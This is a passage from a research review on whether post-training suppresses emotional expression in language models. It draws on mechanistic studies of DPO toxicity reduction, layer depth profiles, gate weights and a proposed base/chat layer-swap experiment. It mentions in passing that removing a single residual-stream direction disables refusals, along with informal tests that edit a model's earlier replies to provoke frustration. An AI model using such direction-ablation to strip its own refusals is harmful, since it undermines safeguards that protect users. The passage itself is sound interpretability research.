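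But the base models expressed little frustration on these puzzles, which left little suppression to detect. The 20 tokens were also neutral, so they could have kept the rest of the reply calm, which is how shallow suppression would work. Nobody tested shorter openings, so the experiment can't show how suppression changes over the first few tokens.

Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, offer stronger but less controlled evidence of recovery. They rewrote the model's first six replies in a conversation to sound more frustrated, then let it continue. Gemma 3's later replies stayed at the same level of frustration. Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply in the next replies and stayed below the threshold for high frustration, though it was still above its usual level on mathematical puzzles.

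Gemma 4 started a new turn each time, so it had a fresh assistant header, similar to the inserted header that brought back refusals in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Gemma 4 may reset its tone at the start of each turn but still continue a frustrated sentence in the middle of one. Gemma 3 had the same fresh headers and did not recover, so a header alone isn't enough. Dhoot and Shah did not test a base model. They also mention evidence that models can sometimes detect edited replies, and detecting an edit might itself change the tone. Their result comes from an informal post and needs a proper replication.

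In models that reason before they answer, the first tokens of the reply are not the first tokens the model writes, which complicates the question. When users repeatedly rejected Gemma 4's answers, its visible replies became more frustrated while its written reasoning stayed dispassionate. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both the reasoning and the replies. The error bars were wide, but if the Gemma result holds, a long stretch of calm text just before the reply did not keep the reply calm. To test whether suppression is limited to the first few tokens in such models, an experiment would have to supply an emotional opening for the reasoning and the reply separately.

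Soligo has suggested comparing the output distributions of Gemma's base and chat-tuned models on the same frustrated openings next, to find out whether Gemma's distress is a return to base-model behaviour or something that post-training shaped. Calculating δ for emotional words at every token position in those openings would give the first curve of how emotional suppression changes with position. Including Qwen and OLMo would be even more informative, since post-training made those models calmer.

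## Whether suppression sits in a few layers and neurons or is spread through the network

If post-training weakens the path from emotion representations to emotional words, the change could be concentrated in a small part of the network or consist of tiny adjustments almost everywhere. Research on the best-studied parallel, training models to avoid toxic language, suggests that the change is spread out. In four models, the neurons that most directly promote toxicity accounted for at most a quarter of the training's effect. Studies of emotion have mostly measured how much the representations change at each depth, and the results differ between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2. Swapping layers between a base model and its chat-tuned version would be a more direct test.

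### Three meanings of "localised"

| Where a change could be concentrated | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Depth: a few layers | Join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, and see which half brings the behaviour with it |
| Components: a few neurons or attention heads, or one direction in the residual stream | Patch those activations from one model into the other, or remove the direction, and measure how much of the behaviour changes |
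| Weights: a few of the numbers that training adjusted | Compare the two models' weights, then transplant some of them or retrain only some of them |

The tests can give different results for the same behaviour. Laubrock found that post-training changed how models used information they already represented. When Laubrock joined layers from different training stages, the weights responsible for this change were in the early layers for judgements about authorship and in the middle layers for judgements about negated statements, not near the output as the first finding might suggest.

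The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its importance. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changed feed-forward weights more than attention weights in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. But changes in attention can still affect behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how cues in a prompt bias a model's answer, and swapped attention patterns (which earlier tokens each position reads from) between training checkpoints. In the Tulu models, swapping a single layer's patterns gave transfer scores of 0.64 and 0.68, while random sets of six layers from elsewhere in the network always scored below 0.3. The single-layer scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers identified that layer using the same test items.

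Post-training can also affect components unevenly, strengthening one group while barely changing another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Heads that carry a user's stated opinion had effects about a third larger after tuning, while the effects of heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

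### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a 24-layer version of GPT-2 before and after DPO. Each feed-forward layer in this model is a sum over neurons:

output = Σ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *x* is the residual stream. The function σ turns the match between *x* and the key vector *k*ᵢ into neuron *i*'s activation, and the value vector *v*ᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream.

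The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments to find a direction for toxicity, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to it. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words when read with the logit lens. After DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

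DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic key and value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But DPO shifted the residual stream reaching the toxic neurons in a consistent direction, away from their key vectors, so the neurons activated less strongly.

The shift came from many small changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative value instead of zero, so each one adds a small negative multiple of its value vector to the residual stream. DPO had moved most of these value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the overall shift, and the negative multiplier reversed those changes. Added up over thousands of neurons, they moved the residual stream far enough to avoid activating the toxic neurons.

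To confirm that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues made seven of them much easier to trigger, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, but not that DPO worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activity, because activating a few of them strongly enough could overcome suppression anywhere in the network.

A similar mechanism for emotion could look like gating or like weaker activation, depending on which layer is measured. Suppose early layers represent a situation as sad, and neurons in later layers respond by promoting words like "grief". If post-training moved the residual stream away from those neurons' key vectors, a probe in the early layers would detect as much sadness as before, but that sadness would have a lower gain on those words. A probe after the neurons would detect less sadness. Studies of gating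 therefore need to measure activation at several depths.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from lower activations in toxic neurons. In the pre-DPO model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. If DPO worked by dampening toxic neurons, this should have lowered toxicity almost as much as DPO itself.

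| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxicity direction accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter set, limited to neurons that promote recognisably toxic tokens, accounted for 20% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

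Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction, and the others wrote more. The fall in toxicity is the net effect of these opposing changes.

The researchers sorted the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, by whether each one's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away became more active. Patching only the neurons that had actively promoted toxicity produced 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 2% to 7% in the other models. In Llama, this group contained about 61,000 neurons. Patching all four groups gave the much larger reductions in the table.

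The four groups together make up more than half of the feed-forward neurons, so the success of patching them is evidence of a widespread change. That success is also partly due to the researchers selecting only neurons that had moved in the right direction, which is probably why the patch outperformed DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it didn't use any activations from after DPO. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, using the direction of each neuron's value vector to choose the change that would lower toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and the other three models scored slightly lower than their DPO versions. Text quality fell slightly on one measure. Small changes to many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

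Both groups of researchers suspect the change is diffuse because DPO discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mostly added "wrappers" in late layers. If they are right, how widely suppression is spread depends on the training method. A commercial assistant usually goes through several kinds of training, so its emotional suppression, if it has any, could combine diffuse changes with late-layer wrappers.

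As described earlier, 560 neurons and heads were enough to make a Llama model's replies angry or sad, but post-training may suppress these emotions elsewhere in the model. In the toxicity experiments, a few neurons could restore toxic behaviour even though most of the suppression was outside them.

### Refusal and the single direction

Refusal seems to work the opposite way. Sofroniew and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction from the residual stream suppresses refusals entirely.

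But a behaviour can depend on one direction and still involve thousands of neurons, if each writes a little along that direction. Toxicity seems to work partly this way. When Yang and colleagues subtracted one toxicity direction from the last layer's output, toxicity fell 50% to 94% as much as it did under DPO, even though the most toxic neurons accounted for little of DPO's effect. (They limited the strength of the subtraction to keep the text fluent, so these percentages are not upper limits.) This shows that the direction influences toxic words, though DPO may also have reduced toxicity in other ways.

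Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. In Du and colleagues' Llama comparison, the base model's direction barely affected the chat-tuned model's refusals, so post-training partly creates the direction that does affect them. Describing toxicity may also take more than one direction. When Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic value vectors into three main directions, each promoted different toxic tokens, and many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

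In Sonnet 4.5, post-training shifted emotion activations in almost the same way on neutral and challenging prompts, which hints at a common direction for emotion. Adding one fixed vector to the residual stream before every reply would produce this pattern. Researchers could estimate such a vector by averaging the difference between the chat-tuned and base models' residual streams just before a reply. If the vector suppresses emotional words, subtracting it from the chat-tuned model's stream should make them more likely than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

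The average difference would also contain everything else that post-training changed, such as formatting habits. A stricter version would subtract only the part along the emotion vectors. Even a clear result would locate the suppression only in the residual stream, because the vector could still come from small weight changes throughout the network, as the shift in GPT-2 did.

### Depth profiles in Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2

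In Sonnet 4.5, the differences between the base and post-trained models' emotion activations grow steadily from the early layers to the mid-late ones. Sofroniew and colleagues measured these differences at the colon before the reply, where they think later layers reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to write. If so, post-training would have more to change in those layers.

That is plausible, but the profile doesn't show which layers' weights are responsible. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so a difference can keep growing past the layers that caused it. The emotion probes are also less well developed in early layers, which could make early shifts look smaller than they are.

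In related work on Gemma 2, Hollowell correlated the base model's table of similarities between emotions with the chat-tuned model's table at each layer. Perturbation is one minus this correlation, so zero means tuning left the pattern of similarities unchanged. The activation shift is the average size of the change in the 171 probe readings on neutral dialogues.

| Measure | Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
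|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| | 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
| | 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| | 27B without its last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |
| Activation shift | 2B | 0.0122 | 0.0131 | 0.0072 |
| | 9B | 0.0098 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| | 27B | 0.0135 | 0.0106 | 0.0152 |

Perturbation rises from each third of the layers to the next at every model size, though it remains small. In the 27B pair, the rise in the late third comes entirely from the last two layers, where perturbation jumps from 0.006 to 0.088 and then 0.176. Without those layers, the late third is the least perturbed. Activation shifts don't grow steadily with depth at any size.

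The jump in the 27B pair also doesn't fit suppression. It comes mostly from the base model, whose emotion geometry departs from its earlier pattern in the final layers. Hollowell confirmed this by extracting the vectors again with two different random seeds. Between layers 43 and 45, the correlation between the main emotion axis and human ratings of valence falls by 0.24 in the base model but doesn't fall in the chat-tuned model. If post-training were removing emotion just before the output, the chat-tuned model should lose emotional structure in these layers, but it keeps more than the base model does.

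Sonnet and Gemma share one pattern, in which early layers shift in one way and later layers in another. Gemma's shifts correlate at 0.53 to 0.65 between layers on the same side of the divide and at close to zero between layers on opposite sides. This makes it less likely that post-training adds a single emotional offset early in the network that later layers carry forward. The dividing layer varied widely among the Gemma models, and Hollowell does not interpret its position.

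The two studies' results may differ partly because Hollowell's text had no chat formatting. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at every depth on web text, but differed in later layers on prompts that tested instruction following. Hollowell's measurements could therefore miss changes in later layers that appear only when Gemma acts as an assistant.

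Each emotion may also need its own layer-by-layer measurement, because an average over all emotions could hide suppression that affects only sadness or only joy. Hollowell describes an experiment in which Venkatesh (2026) patched activations from short good-news and bad-news scenarios in three small chat-tuned models. Negative valence depended mostly on early layers, while positive valence peaked in middle to late layers.

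None of these profiles measures an effect on the words a model produces. Only one experiment described so far compared layers by their effect on emotional text. It used extra training to calm Gemma 3, and this worked best in the middle layers, but the training was not part of Google's original post-training.

### Training that adds emotional skills

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that training for emotion tasks mainly changed one part of the feed-forward layers, called the gate projection. Newer models such as Llama and Gemma have three sets of feed-forward weights:

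output = *W*down (σ(*W*gate *x*) ⊙ *W*up *x*)

*W*up computes a value for each neuron, *W*gate computes a multiplier for that value, and *W*down writes the result back to the residual stream.

The researchers compared models before and after training on tasks such as emotion recognition, sentiment analysis and depression detection. In versions of one emotion model with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the gate weights changed more than any other set of weights. Training on mathematics problems under the same settings mostly changed the up-projection weights (*W*up), so the pattern isn't a general effect of training.

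They then tested whether the gate weights were responsible for the new skill. They transplanted selected weights from the emotion-trained model into the original and, separately, trained only selected weights from the start. The table shows average scores on eight emotion and sentiment benchmarks.

| Weights changed | Transplanted | Trained from the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.99 | 58.99 |
| Attention | 60.00 | 73.91 |
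| Attention and *W*up | 62.96 | 73.71 |
| Attention and *W*down | 63.75 | 64.72 |
| Attention and *W*gate | 74.02 | 74.06 |

Transplanting the gate weights along with the attention weights raised the score by 14 points compared with transplanting attention alone. But when the researchers trained only the attention weights, the model scored almost as well as with attention and gates together. This skill evidently tends to end up in the gate weights when training can change every weight. The model can also learn it without changing the gates, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that gates are the main site of emotional ability.

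These results are limited evidence about suppression because the training taught models to recognise emotion in other people's speech and text, and the benchmarks measured recognition. Suppression would reduce the emotional words in a model's own replies, and training for that could change quite different weights. The results also don't show what happens when a base model becomes an assistant, because Zhang and colleagues compared general models with emotion-trained ones.

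The gating hypothesis and the gates in this architecture share a name only by coincidence. A gate in this architecture is a multiplier inside every feed-forward neuron, whatever the neuron represents, and base models have as many gates as chat-tuned ones. The gating hypothesis is about the total effect of an emotion vector on emotional words. Post-training could lower that effect by changing the gate weights, by changing attention, or through a shift in the residual stream like the one in GPT-2. A change in the gate weights could also make a model more emotional.

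### Swapping layers between the base and chat-tuned models

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, developed a layer swap that researchers could adapt for emotion. It divides the base and chat-tuned models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers on the same text. For emotion, the measurement would be

*Y* = logit of an emotional word − logit of a sober word

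at a point in a reply where either word would fit. In the invented example below, *Y* is 2 in the base model and −1 in the chat-tuned one. The columns show four ways in which post-training could have produced that drop.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Upper layers suppress | Lower layers suppress | Both contribute equally | Suppression needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
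| Base | Chat-tuned | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chat-tuned | Base | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chat-tuned | Chat-tuned | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column matters because researchers who swapped the upper layers only in the chat-tuned model would see *Y* rise from −1 to 2 and conclude that those layers suppress emotion on their own. Putting the chat-tuned upper layers on top of the base model's lower layers would show that they don't.

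Zhou found a milder form of this dependence in all five base and instruction-tuned pairs tested, on prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned upper layers raised the logit of the tuned model's preferred token, relative to the base model's, by 2.44 with input from the tuned lower layers but only 0.76 with input from the base model's lower layers. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, the increase on mathematics prompts was over three with either input, so post-training doesn't always make the upper layers depend on the tuned lower layers.

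Training can also change how layers divide the work when the target replies stay the same. Zhou trained models to give identical replies to either ordinary instructions or made-up codes such as "::DAX::". In all six comparisons, training with the codes made the upper layers depend more on the same model's lower layers. Two equally calm assistants could therefore suppress emotion in different parts of the network, so a result from one pair of models might not hold for another.

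Moving the dividing line through the network would show how concentrated the suppression is. The hybrids' scores should change abruptly as the line passes a few layers if those layers cause most of the drop in *Y*, and gradually if the whole network contributes.

The swap alone can't distinguish gating from weaker activation or a general preference for sober words. To tell them apart, researchers would repeat the earlier dose-response test in each combination, adding the "sad" vector in the lower layers. The dose would pass through both halves, so a lower slope with the chat-tuned upper layers would mean that those layers dampen its effect. Measuring the activation of "sad" where the halves meet, without the added vector, would show whether the lower layers had already weakened it.

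Zhou measured the dependence between layers at the first token where the two models disagreed. The dependence was 56% as large at later disagreements, and it almost vanished when Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed. A study of emotion should therefore choose its words and positions before looking at the results, or it will mostly sample places where the models differ most. It also needs pairs of unemotional words for comparison, because a hybrid's upper layers receive input unlike any in their training, which could disturb any prediction. Putting a model's own activations back into it should reproduce its output exactly, as it did in Zhou's experiments.

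General benchmarks would probably be too coarse to locate any suppression. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models in both directions and found only small changes in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and toxicity. Measuring the logits of particular words can detect much smaller effects.

If the layer swap traced the suppression to a group of layers, researchers could then swap only the attention or feed-forward weights in those layers, and patch individual neurons and heads, to see how few components account for it. Qwen 2.5 32B would be a good model to start with because Zhou has already run the layer swap on its base and chat-tuned versions, and *Gemma Needs Help* found that post-training lowered the distress the model expressed.
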